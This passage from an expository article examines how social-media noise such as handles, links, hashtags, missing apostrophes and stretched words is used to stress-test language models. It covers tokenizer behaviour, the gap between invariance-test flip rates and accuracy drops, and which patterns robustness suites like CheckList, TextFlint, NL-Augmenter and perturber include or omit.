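# Social-media noise as a stress test for language models: handles, links, contractions and punctuation

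## Social-media noise and how a model's response to it is measured

Posts on services such as Twitter (now X) and Reddit contain features that edited text mostly lacks: handles (user names preceded by @), links, hashtags, slang, emoji, missing apostrophes, and runs of exclamation marks. Researchers who build language software call these features noise, and each one is a noise pattern. In a stress test for noise, researchers add or alter one pattern in a text without changing the meaning, then check whether a language model still gives the same answer. The models range from small classifiers, which assign one label from a fixed list (such as positive or negative), to the large language models behind chat assistants.

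Interest in the subject began when standard language programs did badly on social-media text. Eisenstein (2013), in *What to do about bad language on the internet*, collected several earlier examples. A program for labelling parts of speech got 97% of words right in Wall Street Journal text but only 85% on Twitter. A program for finding names fell from 86% to 44% on a score that penalizes both missed names and false ones. But tweets differ from newspaper articles in topic, vocabulary, grammar and length as well as in their handles and hashtags, so these figures don't show which difference lowered the scores. A stress test changes one feature at a time to isolate its effect.

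### The patterns in one post

Here is an invented complaint about an airline:

> @pi9QDK They dont care and the wait was soooo long!!! https://t.co/PWK1jb #TravelFail

A copy-editor would print "They don't care and the wait was so long!" Six noise patterns make up the difference.

| Noise pattern | In the post | In edited text | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | @pi9QDK | nothing, or a name | addresses or mentions a user |
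| Link | https://t.co/PWK1jb | nothing, or a reference | points to another page |
| Hashtag | #TravelFail | nothing | files the post under a topic |
| Contraction without apostrophe | dont | don't | saves a keystroke, or is a slip |
| Stretched word | soooo | so | adds emphasis |
| Repeated punctuation | !!! | ! | adds emphasis |

In *Treebanking User-Generated Content*, Sanguinetti, Cassidy and colleagues (2020) surveyed 21 collections of grammatically annotated web text and sorted the oddities in them by function. They class handles, hashtags and links as "meta-language" tokens, which help people communicate on the platform and usually aren't part of the sentence's grammar. Stretched words and repeated punctuation are marks of expressiveness, which stand in for tone of voice and facial expression. Emoticons are also in this group, though they can replace words too, as when a French writer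 uses the heart "<3" for the verb "love". The other groups cover patterns that don't appear in the post above: spellings that save effort ("ppl", "Happy Birthday 2 me"), words run together or split apart ("gonna", "be tween"), disguised swear words, and autocorrect errors.

A hashtag's position in a sentence matters as much as its type. *How Noisy Social Media Text, How Diffrnt Social Media Sources?* (Baldwin, Cook and colleagues, 2013) contrasts "love this #awesome view out of my window" with "Swinging with the besties! #awesome". In the first, the hashtag is an adjective, so a test that deletes or swaps it changes the sentence's wording as well as the noise. Deleting it from the second leaves a complete sentence.

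### Errors and conventions

For a program trained on newspapers, typos and hashtags are equally unusual input, but they have different causes, so a test has to imitate them differently. "Becuase" is an error, while a handle follows the platform's rules, and the mention would stop working without its @. Slang such as "tbh" (to be honest) is a looser convention. "Dont" could be an error or a convention, and Sanguinetti and colleagues concede that an annotator who has only the text can only guess what the writer intended.

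Eisenstein attributes much non-standard spelling to choice, with writers using it to mark a stance, an identity or a degree of informality. He doubts two popular explanations, that the writers cannot spell and that the length limit forces them to shorten words. Against the first, he cites research on text messages that found no significant difference in literacy scores between people who use non-standard vocabulary and people who do not. He tested the second on a million English tweets from the days of the 140-character limit. If the limit drove people to write "goin", that spelling should appear mostly in messages close to 140 characters. But tweets with "goin" averaged 72 characters and tweets with "going" 83, and the other four shortenings he checked also appeared in shorter tweets, on average, than their standard spellings. Digital Trends blamed lack of room when it reported a count by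 the monitoring company Brandwatch in which apostrophe mistakes were the most common errors on Twitter, but Eisenstein's averages make that explanation look weak.

Plain misspellings are less common on social media than its reputation suggests, although the best-known evidence is limited to ten words and the hit counts of a search engine. In *Social Media Is NOT that Bad!*, Rello and Baeza-Yates (2012) took ten frequently misspelled English words, divided the number of pages with the misspelling by the number with the correct form, and averaged the ten ratios. A score of zero means perfect spelling. In 2012, English-language social media scored 0.164, still worse than the web as a whole at 0.107. Twitter scored 0.154 and Wikipedia 0.038. The gap between social media and the whole web had narrowed since a year earlier, when the scores were 0.220 and 0.047. The same two researchers had drawn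 a gloomier conclusion from those earlier figures in *How Bad Do You Spell?*, a 2011 study that its publisher posted online in 2021.

Baldwin and colleagues measured the share of words in each source that were missing from a spell-checker's dictionary. After they removed handles, hashtags and links that were not part of a sentence, the share was about 24% on Twitter, 18% in forum posts, 19% in Wikipedia and 17% in the British National Corpus, a collection of mostly edited text. Removing these lowered Twitter's share by about a third, or some 12 percentage points. Replacing known misspellings and slang with standard forms lowered it by only two more. Two points is a lower bound, because a lookup list misses spellings that nobody has recorded, but on this count handles, hashtags and links account for far more of the unlisted words on Twitter than nonstandard spelling does.

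In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found that training a translation system on artificial typos helped with real typos but did almost nothing for Reddit comments. They conjecture that misspellings are a relatively small part of what distinguishes such text. However, in *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) counted 2.18 spelling errors per 100 tokens in English Reddit comments they had selected for being noisy, compared with 0.21 in a set of news sentences.

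### How a tokenizer cuts the post

Before a language model processes a post, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often pieces of words, and the model works on the sequence of tokens. The usual method is byte-pair encoding. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) describes a procedure that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that occur often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. That size is 30,000 to 64,000 tokens in typical single-language models and about 200,000 in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings remain split into several.

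Output from GPT-4's tokenizer shows the effect. UNC Charlotte's *TokenizationExamples* (2026) gives the result for "soooo much rrrracing in Kannapolis this Summer!", with a bar here for each cut:

`so|ooo| much| r|rr|r|acing| in| Kann|apolis| this| Summer|!`

The ordinary words each become a single token that includes the space before the word. "Soooo" is split into two tokens, "rrrracing" into four, and the name of a small city into two. Invented names are also split. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) shows the name of the company's own tokenizer, tiktoken, split into "t", "ik" and "token".

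A random handle does worse still, because of a step that precedes the merging. A set of rules, the pre-tokenizer, first divides the text at boundaries that no token may cross. The rules for GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, separate letters, digits and punctuation. Apply them to the invented post and the handle falls into at least four pieces:

`@|pi|9|QDK`

The link falls into at least nine:

`https|://|t|.|co|/|PWK|1|jb`

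Merging can only happen inside these pieces, so a string as rare as "QDK" may well split again. The handle and the link take up at least thirteen tokens, while the complaint has nine words. How a number splits depends partly on chance. According to a fast.ai tutorial, *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), GPT-2 encodes 127 as one token and 677 as two because of what the training sample happened to contain. Occasionally a user name gets its own token. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, pointed in 2023 to " davidjl", a single token that GPT-4 garbled when a user asked it to repeat the string.

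The same rules split contractions at the apostrophe. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer cuts "I'm" into "I" and "'m", and "don't" into "don" and "'t". It leaves "dont" in one piece because there is no apostrophe, and whether the word then becomes one token or several depends on how often it appears in the tokenizer's training sample. The model therefore receives different token sequences for "don't" and "dont", although a reader hardly notices the difference.

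A word directly after # has no space in front of it, which can change how it is tokenized. *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it?* (2022) lists " signature" with a leading space as one token, "signature" without it as "sign" and "ature", and "SIGNATURE" as "SIGN" and "ATURE". Newer tokenizer rules help a little with hashtags that run words together. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer*, notes that these rules split "ChatGPT" before its second run of capitals. They would separate "Travel" from "Fail" in the same way.

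Wegmann and colleagues found evidence that splitting text into more tokens does not always make a model's answers worse. They trained small models (110 million parameters) that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on four language-understanding tasks, with clean text and with artificial typos. A vocabulary of just 500 tokens, which splits nearly every word into fragments, gave the lowest score of the five sizes on clean text, 78.5 against 81.7 for a vocabulary of 32,000. With typos it gave the highest, 71.6 against 68.4. A swapped letter is less disruptive when most words are already in fragments. Tokenizer output alone therefore cannot show whether a fragmented handle harms a model's answer, so the effect has to be measured.

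### Invariance tests, flip rate and accuracy drop

The measurement starts with a perturbation, a rule that changes a text in one defined way, such as "append a random handle" or "delete every apostrophe". A perturbation is meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, which depends on the task. Deleting apostrophes doesn't change a post's topic, but it may remove the evidence needed to decide whether two posts have the same author, one of the tasks on which Wegmann and colleagues tested their models. Stretching a word for emphasis may also change the correct answer. Eisenstein cites work in which stretched words signalled subjectivity and sentiment, so a model that rates "soooo long" as angrier than "so long" may be right.

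Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave the procedure its current name, the invariance test, in *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper that introduced the CheckList testing toolkit. The tester perturbs an input without changing its meaning, and the model fails on that input if its prediction changes. Their examples include the random handle and short link in the post above, which they appended to tweets about airlines. All five sentiment models they tried failed some of the time. They use a separate directional test for perturbations that should change the prediction. For example, after adding "You are lame." to a tweet, the tester checks that the predicted sentiment has not become more positive.

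An invariance test needs no correct labels, because it compares the model's output on the altered post with its output on the original. A tester can therefore run a million unlabelled posts overnight, and can test a commercial system without knowing anything about its training. However, the test cannot detect consistent errors, so a classifier that answers "negative" to everything passes. Somebody also still has to decide whether each perturbation rule preserves meaning, though once per rule rather than for every post.

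Two numbers summarise the outcome over many inputs. Write $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the clean texts, $T$ for the perturbation, $f$ for the model and $y_i$ for the correct answer to $x_i$. The flip rate is the share of inputs on which the output differs between the clean and the perturbed version:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(T(x_i)) \neq f(x_i)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the clean inputs minus accuracy on the perturbed ones, and it does need the labels:

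$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) = y_i\right] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(T(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

Chat models often pick each token partly at random, so the same text sent twice can get two different answers. A tester should therefore send the clean texts twice and record how often the answers differ. This gives a baseline flip rate to compare against before attributing any changes to the noise.

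The two measures can disagree badly. Suppose a two-class model labels 1,000 posts as positive or negative and gets 850 right. After the perturbation, 40 of its right answers turn wrong and 38 of its wrong answers turn right. It now has 850 − 40 + 38 = 848 right answers, and the accuracy drop is 0.2 percentage points. Yet 78 posts have changed label, a flip rate of 7.8%. In general, with $b$ answers going from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, a two-class model has

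$$\text{accuracy drop} = \frac{b-c}{N}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{N}$$

The flip rate is always at least as large as the drop in accuracy, because predictions that become wrong and predictions that become right both add to the flip rate but offset each other in accuracy. With three or more classes, the flip rate can be larger still, since a prediction can also change from one wrong answer to another.

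A significance test on accuracy would not reveal the problem either. McNemar's test, which Wegmann and colleagues use to compare models on the same examples, uses only the cases that changed and tests whether changes in one direction significantly outnumber those in the other. Here the statistic is $(40-38)^2/(40+38) \approx 0.05$, far below the 3.84 required at the usual 5% level, so the test would correctly find no evidence of a change in accuracy. That is reassuring for somebody who wants to know the average mood of a thousand customers, but less so for the 78 customers whose complaints went to a different queue because of a random handle.

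## Which patterns the robustness suites contain and which they omit

A robustness suite packages many perturbations together, sometimes with data and scoring, so that researchers can test different models in the same way. A model's result on a suite covers only the patterns in that suite. CheckList included random handles and links in 2020. Most later suites left both out, although some added hashtags, emoji or stretched words.

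*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 general transformations and 60 for particular tasks. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), a platform from Facebook AI and Stanford University, ranks uploaded models and takes its robustness perturbations from TextFlint. *NL-Augmenter* (Dhole, Gangal and colleagues, 2021) contains 117 transformations contributed by volunteers.

Three more suites appeared in 2026 and target large language models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters standard benchmarks and measures how much models' scores and rankings change. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) does something similar with smaller open models. IBM's *perturber* (Tran, 2026) is a service that only alters text, while other software runs and scores the model.

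| Suite | Handles | Links | Hashtags | Contractions | Added punctuation | Missing punctuation | Emoji | Slang | Stretched words | Typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFlint, 2021 | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | yes |
| Dynaboard, 2021 | – | – | – | yes | unclear | unclear | – | – | – | yes |
| NL-Augmenter, 2021 | – | – | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | yes | yes | – | yes |
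| Brittlebench, 2026 | – | – | – | – | quotation marks only | – | – | – | – | yes |
| LANTERN, 2026 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | one doubled letter | yes |
| perturber, 2026 | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes | conversion only | – | yes | yes |

A dash means the catalogue lists no such perturbation. "Unclear" marks a transformation called only "Punctuation", which could mean adding marks or removing them. The NL-Augmenter row is based on the names of the transformations, and the Brittlebench row is based on the examples its builders give for each of their four groups.

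### What became of handles and links

TextFlint's TwitterType transformation adds a handle and a link to a text, and none of the five later suites in the table names an equivalent. The example that Gui and colleagues print for TwitterType has no hashtag, but NL-Augmenter has two hashtag transformations, Add Hash-Tags and Hashtagify. This comparison excludes three other well-known suites, AugLy, PromptRobust and the robustness perturbations in Stanford's HELM benchmark, which may differ.

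Only Dynaboard's builders dropped handles and links in the strict sense, because they worked directly from TextFlint and chose what to keep. They kept seven transformations:

- Contraction turns "will not" into "won't".
- Keyboard swaps in a neighbouring key, as in "worf" for "word".
- Ocr imitates the errors of scanning software, as in "l1ke" for "like".
- Punctuation changes the punctuation marks.
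- SpellingError uses common misspellings, such as "difinately".
- Typos inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces a letter at random.
- WordCase changes the case, for instance to all capitals.

Ma and colleagues say they chose these seven transformations because they focus on typographical errors. That explains most of the list but not all, since contractions such as "won't" are correct English and capitals are usually a choice of style. Their main text illustrates robustness with a "baaaad restuarant", which contains a stretched word as well as a typo, yet none of the transformations is designed to stretch words.

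The choice affected what the leaderboards could show. Dynaboard's robustness score is the percentage of predictions that stay the same after perturbation. By default, task performance makes up half of a model's overall score, and speed, memory use, fairness and robustness share the other half. If they share it equally, robustness counts for an eighth of the total. Two of the four tasks were sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection, both common uses of language software on social media. A model that changed its hate-speech label whenever a post mentioned a user would have lost no robustness points. Ma and colleagues did expect the measure to "evolve and improve over time".

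NL-Augmenter's organisers put out an open call for transformations written as short Python programs and offered co-authorship in return. Reviewers checked each submission against a style guide, required test cases and encouraged novelty. The 117 accepted transformations include Pig Latin, the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and a good deal of social-media language. Besides the two for hashtags, there are Emojify, Emoji Icon Transformation, Emoji Addition for Sentiment Data, Slangificator and Urban Thesaurus Swap. The "mentions" in another entry, English Mention Replacement for NER, are phrases that name a person, place or organisation, not social-media handles. NER stands for named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text.

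An open call attracted a Pig Latin entry but none named for handles, links or stretched words. This weakens the explanation that the suites' omissions reflect the tastes of a few small teams.

NL-Augmenter also defines meaning preservation more loosely than an invariance test requires. Dhole and colleagues accept "quasi-paraphrases", which include noise, deliberate and accidental mistakes, and variation between social groups. They label each transformation by hand, for example as always preserving the meaning or possibly changing it. In their own tests on four classifiers based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa, 22 transformations labelled as highly meaning-preserving lowered performance more on average than 20 labelled "possibly changed". They call this result surprising, and it may mean that the classifiers were fragile or the labels unreliable. Anyone who borrows a transformation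 for an invariance test should therefore check on their own task that it preserves meaning.

### The same name for different edits

Two suites with a "yes" in the same column may still alter the text differently. Contractions are the clearest case. TextFlint's transformation produces the standard form, with its apostrophe. perturber has a similar transformation and a separate one that turns "don't" into "dont". Only the second reproduces the pattern in the airline complaint. A model's stability under "contractions" in TextFlint is therefore no evidence that it can handle missing apostrophes.

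The suites differ in a similar way on emoji. The conversions in perturber between emoticons and emoji have no effect on text that contains neither. To judge by its name, NL-Augmenter's Emoji Addition for Sentiment Data can add emoji to text that has none.

LANTERN's letter duplication doubles one random letter in randomly chosen words. In a finance question from one of the benchmarks, it produces "diividend", "aat" and "yyear", which look more like typos than word stretching. A writer who stretches a word for emphasis usually repeats the letter several times and picks a word that carries feeling, as in "soooo long".

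LANTERN's other two edits to questions introduce keyboard errors and remove letters. Kodavali and Singh apply each edit to 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in a question, which gives nine altered versions of every benchmark. They also change the answer options, for example by replacing a wrong option with "None of these" or "All of the above", or the correct option with "None of these". For a test of instruction-following, they change the instructions, for example by requesting four responses instead of two. These last changes alter the task, so a drop in score after them measures something other than sensitivity to noise.

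Brittlebench sorts its perturbations by the part of the prompt they affect. Word manipulation covers typos, extra spaces, and words split or merged. Augmentation adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and padding surrounds the prompt with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks. The fourth group consists of paraphrases. The suite lowered current models' average performance by as much as about 21%, which shows that they are sensitive to form. Apart from typos, however, the examples given for the four groups include nothing specific to social media. Quotation marks are the only punctuation they add, so repeated exclamation marks such as "!!!" are missing.

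### How perturber works

Every row of the table includes typos, but Tran points out that two studies reporting results for "typos" may have tested different edits, because research teams tend to write their own. The public catalogue in perturber is an attempt to standardize the definitions. It contains 68 perturbations in 11 families, and each perturbation has a name, a description and parameters that other researchers can cite.

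A user gives the program a text, the name of one perturbation, any parameters and a seed, and the program returns the altered text. The seed is a number that fixes random choices, such as which words to misspell, and it defaults to zero. Tran calls the program "stateless" because it keeps no record of earlier calls. The same inputs always give the same output, except for perturbations that use a language model to rewrite the text. Tran ran the other 63 perturbations 20 times with each of five seeds and found no differences between runs with the same seed. The Python library and the network service also gave identical output in all 378 comparisons.

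The user combines perturbations by feeding the output of one call into the next, and the order can change the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". Anyone imitating a post with several noise patterns therefore has to record the order as well as the seeds.

For social-media noise, perturber can drop apostrophes, shorten "do not" to "don't", stretch "so" into "sooo", remove a sentence's opening capital and final full stop, and convert emoticons. In one of Tran's examples, the stretching perturbation also repeats a punctuation mark, turning "Which describes a chemical change?" into "Whichhhh describes a chemical change????". There is no separate entry for slang, although a language model can rewrite a text in a "casual" register.

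No entry in Tran's tables adds a handle, a link or a hashtag. Sixty of the public perturbations they describe count as natural changes that a real user could make. The other eight hide instructions in the text or otherwise change the task, and the tool marks them so testers can exclude them.

### Do perturber's edits preserve meaning?

Tran tested whether edits preserve meaning, which many builders take for granted. Llama-3.3-70B served as an LLM judge, a large language model that rates other text. It compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts and labelled whether each pair had the same meaning. The same-meaning rate was 1.00 for formatting edits, such as changes to spacing and line breaks, and 0.74 for word-level edits, which include typos, dropped apostrophes and stretched words. The rate averaged 0.67 across all the perturbations meant to preserve meaning. It was 0.15 for those that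 deliberately change the content, so the judge was not labelling every pair as the same.

All 313 pairs came from six source texts. Tran calls them a smoke corpus, a small set for checking that the software runs, and warns against treating the rates as a validated ranking. With six texts, a single reversed verdict can move the rate for one perturbation by about 17 percentage points. The four texts shown as examples are a question about the capital of France, the sentence about the quick brown fox, a sentence that begins "Their going to the store", and a piece of structured data. None is a social-media post. One verdict also looks doubtful because the judge gave "same" to a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", though Tran prints only the start of each text.

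Romanou and colleagues got a much higher figure for similar edits, finding that 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them. An LLM judge checked 100 cases for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, and three experts labelled 35 more for the riskiest edits, such as typos and merged words. The sample was far larger than Tran's, but the criterion was also easier to meet, because a misspelled or clipped sentence may change slightly in meaning and still have the same correct answer. An invariance test on a defined task only requires the correct answer to stay the same, so the 0.74 does not mean that a quarter of word-level edits are invalid.

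### Fifty changed answers and almost no change in accuracy

Tran also previews results from a larger study on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice school science questions. The study alters only the question and leaves the answer options unchanged. The models rank the options, so random sampling can't explain a changed answer. Tran doesn't name the models.

| Perturbation | Example | Mean change in accuracy, in percentage points |
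|---|---|---|
| Realistic typos | "hWahc is a chemical change?" | −2.30 |
| Stretched words | "Which isss aaaa renewable resource?" | −1.88 |
| Confusable words | "Which off the following…" | −0.85 |
| Extra spaces | a doubled space between words | −0.34 |

Each of these edits turned some correct answers into wrong ones. After the stretching shown in the table, a model switched its answer for the renewable resource from trees to aluminium. Tran describes every edit as one that a real user could make by accident, which is more plausible for a doubled space or "off" for "of" than for "hWahc".

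The confusable-words result is a real case of the gap between flip rate and accuracy drop. The perturbation replaces a word with a similar one, such as "their" with "there", and accuracy barely moves. Yet about fifty answers change on each model. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions here, so the flip rate is about 4.3%, while a drop of 0.85 points amounts to only ten questions. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, then about thirty got worse and twenty got better:

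$$b + c \approx 50, \qquad b - c \approx 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b \approx 30, \; c \approx 20$$

The split is a rough estimate, because some answers may have changed from one wrong option to another and the figure of ten is an average over models. Dynaboard's score counts changed predictions, so it would include all fifty.

### Why the gaps may exist

Ma and colleagues are the only suite builders who give a reason for their selection that bears on handles, which is that they focused on typographical errors. The other explanations below are inferences from what the suites contain.

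One possible reason for omitting handles is that they look out of place in the benchmarks. Six of Brittlebench's eight benchmarks are sets of multiple-choice questions, including MMLU, which covers dozens of school and university subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. The other two cover programming and school mathematics. LANTERN uses MMLU, a harder version of it, GPQA, a set of reasoning puzzles and one test of instruction-following. "@pi9QDK Which is a renewable resource?" looks like a fault in the test file, but so does "Whichhhh describes a chemical change????", which Tran's catalogue can produce.

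Human ratings also count against this explanation, at least for ordinary text. Gui and colleagues had three native speakers rate original and altered texts on a scale of 1 to 5, with 100 pairs for each transformation and task. Adding a handle and a link to reading-comprehension passages lowered the average plausibility rating from 3.39 to 3.24, while random typos lowered it from 3.36 to 3.31. Typos lowered the grammar rating more, from 3.76 to 3.54, compared with a fall from 3.77 to 3.67 for the handle and link. The raters may have found the handle and link slightly odder than typos, but the differences are small, and some transformations raised a score.

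A better explanation, though also an inference, is that the builders of 2026 have in mind a person typing a question to a chatbot. Tran lists typos, inconsistent capitals, ad hoc formatting and reworded phrasing as what makes real input messy, and Romanou and colleagues mention mistakes, typos and alternative ways of asking the same thing. Someone in a hurry will leave out an apostrophe or stretch a word in a chat window just as they would on Twitter, but they have no reason to write an @ before a user name, because nobody would be notified. This fits the table well, since that perturber includes patterns that come from how people type and omits handles and hashtags, which come from how a platform works. Links fit less neatly. People paste them into chatbots, but usually because they want the model to read the page, which makes the link part of the request.

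Builders also copy from one another. Kodavali and Singh say that two earlier studies of perturbed prompts inspired their question edits. Romanou and colleagues consolidate earlier work and add some perturbations of their own, and perturber reimplements ten perturbations from Brittlebench. Once one builder leaves out a pattern, the next is less likely to think of it. The way builders compare suites may make these omissions harder to notice. Brittlebench's overview of eleven earlier works records whether each one alters words, prompts, instructions, phrasing or task-specific features. It has no column that covers TwitterType, and TextFlint gets the same tick for words that a suite containing only typos would get.

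Technical difficulty is unlikely to be the reason for these omissions. A random handle is easier to generate than a convincing typo, and adding one to an exam question leaves the correct answer unchanged, which is how Romanou and colleagues judge whether a change preserves meaning. It would also meet Tran's requirement that a real user could produce the change, at least when the text is a post. Testers can add new perturbations to perturber's register without changing the rest of the program, so they could include handles, links and hashtags and keep the fixed seeds.

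## Tests that add random handles, links and hashtags

In CheckList's test of handles and links, a tester adds a randomly generated handle or link to each tweet in a set of airline tweets and counts how often a sentiment model changes its answer between positive, negative and neutral. The failure rate equals the flip rate as long as each tweet gets only one random string.

In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the altered tweet reads "@JetBlue that selfie was extreme. @pi9QDK". In another, a tweet complaining about being stuck while United's staff took a break has a link added. In both cases, at least one of the five systems they tested changed its answer. The systems were commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and the research models BERT and RoBERTa. The table gives each system's failure rate, in percent, on this test and on four other invariance tests. The typo test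 swaps one character with its neighbour, as in "thakns".

| System, 2020 | Random handle or link | One typo | Neutral word replaced | Place name replaced | Person's name replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 9.6 | 5.6 | 9.4 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Google | 13.4 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 15.1 |
| Amazon | 24.8 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 9.1 |
| BERT | 11.4 | 5.2 | 10.2 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa | 7.4 | 3.8 | 10.2 | 6.4 | 2.4 |

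Adding random strings changed the answers of all five systems more often than a typo did, and more than twice as often for Amazon's service and BERT. However, Google's service changed its answer more often when a place name changed than when random strings were added, and RoBERTa did so more often when one neutral word replaced another.

All five systems are old. BERT dates from 2018 and RoBERTa from 2019, and the other three rates describe what the companies' services returned in 2020. These rates can't be used to predict how a chat model of 2026 would respond to a random handle. The test is still easy to run on any model, so the weaknesses in its comparison with typos still matter.

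### How far the comparison with typos holds

Google's gap of 3.2 percentage points could be due to chance. All ten rates in the first two columns are multiples of 0.2, so each test may have used 500 tweets. If so, and if the two tests drew their tweets separately, the margin of error on that gap is about 4 points. The gaps for the other four systems are larger than their margins of error.

A more serious doubt concerns the number of strings. A tester can add ten different random strings to a tweet, one at a time, and count a failure if any of them changes the answer. Suppose each string has a probability $p$ of changing it, independently of the others. With $k$ strings, the chance of at least one change is

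$$1-(1-p)^k$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $k = 10$ this comes to 9.6%, the same as Microsoft's rate. So a model whose predictions a random handle almost never changes could still have a failure rate of 9.6%. CheckList's results table does not give the number of strings or typos tried on each tweet. If the two tests used different numbers, their rates are not directly comparable.

The typo test also overlaps with the handle test. In one of its examples, the swapped letters are inside the airline's own handle, turning "@JetBlue" into "@JeBtlue". The example tweets for both tests already begin with a handle, so the random handle is usually an additional one. A model that had never seen an @ might react differently to the first handle in a text than to a second.

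Ranking the five systems by their failure rates is also unreliable. BERT and RoBERTa gave the wrong answer on 94.6% and 81.8% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", while the three commercial services each failed on at most 7.6%. The two research models evidently rarely answered "neutral", so they had fewer ways to change an answer. This may partly explain why RoBERTa looks so much steadier than Amazon's service.

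Finally, the test counts every changed label equally, however small the shift in the model's score. Sentiment models usually convert a score into a label, so a tiny shift can change the label of a tweet close to a boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues are more lenient in their directional tests, which a model fails only if its score moves the wrong way by more than 0.1. A tester with access to the scores could apply the same tolerance when adding handles, to separate large shifts from trivial ones.

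### TextFlint's TwitterType

TextFlint's version of the test, TwitterType, adds both a handle and a link. In an example from Gui and colleagues, "I love NLP" becomes "@Smith I love NLP. https://github.com/textflint", with the handle at the start, as in a reply. The added strings look more ordinary than CheckList's "@pi9QDK" and "https://t.co/PWK1jb", since "Smith" is a common surname and the link contains readable words. A tokenizer is less likely to split such strings into many pieces, so TwitterType may be the easier test even though it adds two strings.

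The reasoning behind TwitterType comes from the philosopher of language H. Paul Grice, who described maxims that people normally follow in conversation. One is to say only what is relevant. Gui and colleagues class TwitterType as a breach of that maxim, along with transformations that append or insert unrelated text. They say it suits most language tasks because it doesn't change the meaning or the sentence structure.

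The human raters scored restaurant reviews only slightly lower when a handle and a link were added. The average plausibility rating fell from 4.13 to 4.03 out of 5, and the grammar rating from 3.91 to 3.87. Random typos lowered the grammar rating much more, from 3.89 to 3.17. This difference between the two kinds of noise was much larger than on the reading-comprehension passages. The ratings support the claim that reviews with added handles and links still look like something a person would write. But the raters did not judge whether the opinion in the review had stayed the same, which an invariance test relies on.

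The paper's result tables don't show how TwitterType affected accuracy, although Gui and colleagues ran more than 67,000 evaluations, testing 95 models on thousands of altered datasets. Most of the tables cover transformations designed for one task, such as reversing the opinion about a restaurant's burgers. The authors illustrate the general transformations with typos, replaced names and changed capitals. Changed capitals represent all the sentence-level edits, including TwitterType.

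Gui and colleagues concentrated on task-specific edits because, they suggest, general edits such as simply joining texts may fail to find a model's core defects. Joining several texts into one before a model looked for names in them lowered the average score of ten models only from 91.07 to 89.45, while replacing names with names from a different category lowered it from 91.06 to 44.28. For someone choosing a model to read social-media posts, though, a loss of one or two points from something that appears in a large share of posts may matter more than a much larger loss on sentences that people rarely write.

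### Hashtags made from the text's own words

NL-Augmenter's Add Hash-Tags builds hashtags from words already in the text and appends them. It doesn't use random characters because a hashtag normally names a topic. For example, it might add "#crew #flight" to the invented tweet "The crew was rude and the flight was late." The hashtags add no new information, so the correct label should stay the same.

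Appending a hashtag can change a tweet's meaning if the hashtag repeats a word that expresses sentiment. In "The seats were great but the crew was rude", appending "#great" repeats the praise and appending "#rude" repeats the complaint. A reader who had judged the tweet evenly mixed could reasonably change their mind after either edit. Nouns such as "seats" and "crew" are safer, although "#crew" might still draw attention to the complaint.

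The repeated words also make the result harder to interpret. If adding "#crew #flight" changes a model's answer, the cause could be the hashtags or the repetition of "crew" and "flight". A tester can check which by appending the same words without the # sign. If plain "crew flight" changes as many answers, the # sign isn't the cause.

CheckList's results table includes no sentiment test for hashtags. The closest is the place-name test, where some of the names happen to be hashtags. In one example, a customer wants JetBlue to be the first airline to fly to "# Cuba", and the test replaces Cuba with Canada. The test's failure rates, between 6.4% and 20.8%, combine a few hashtags with many ordinary place names, so they don't measure the effect of hashtags.

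### Other irrelevant text, from BERT to GPT-3.5

In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and two earlier models with 66 TextFlint transformations and about 116,000 test samples. Their main result tables have no row for TwitterType. They used one collection of tweets, for part-of-speech tagging, but reported only the models' scores on the unaltered tweets.

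However, several of the transformations in those tables also add text that should not change the answer. The table below compares the resulting drops, in percentage points, for text-davinci-003, which saw three worked examples in its prompt, and for BERT models trained on each task. Performance is measured by accuracy for film reviews and sentence pairs, by exact matches with the correct answer for reading comprehension, and by a score that combines missed and false names for name finding.

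| Added text | Task | BERT models | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of a film mentioned in the review | sentiment of film reviews | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Summary about a person mentioned in the review | sentiment of film reviews | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Other texts joined to the original | finding names in news | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Distracting sentence in the passage | reading comprehension | 51.3 | 20.3 |
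| Irrelevant text added to a pair of sentences | deciding whether one sentence follows from the other | 29.1 | 31.1 |

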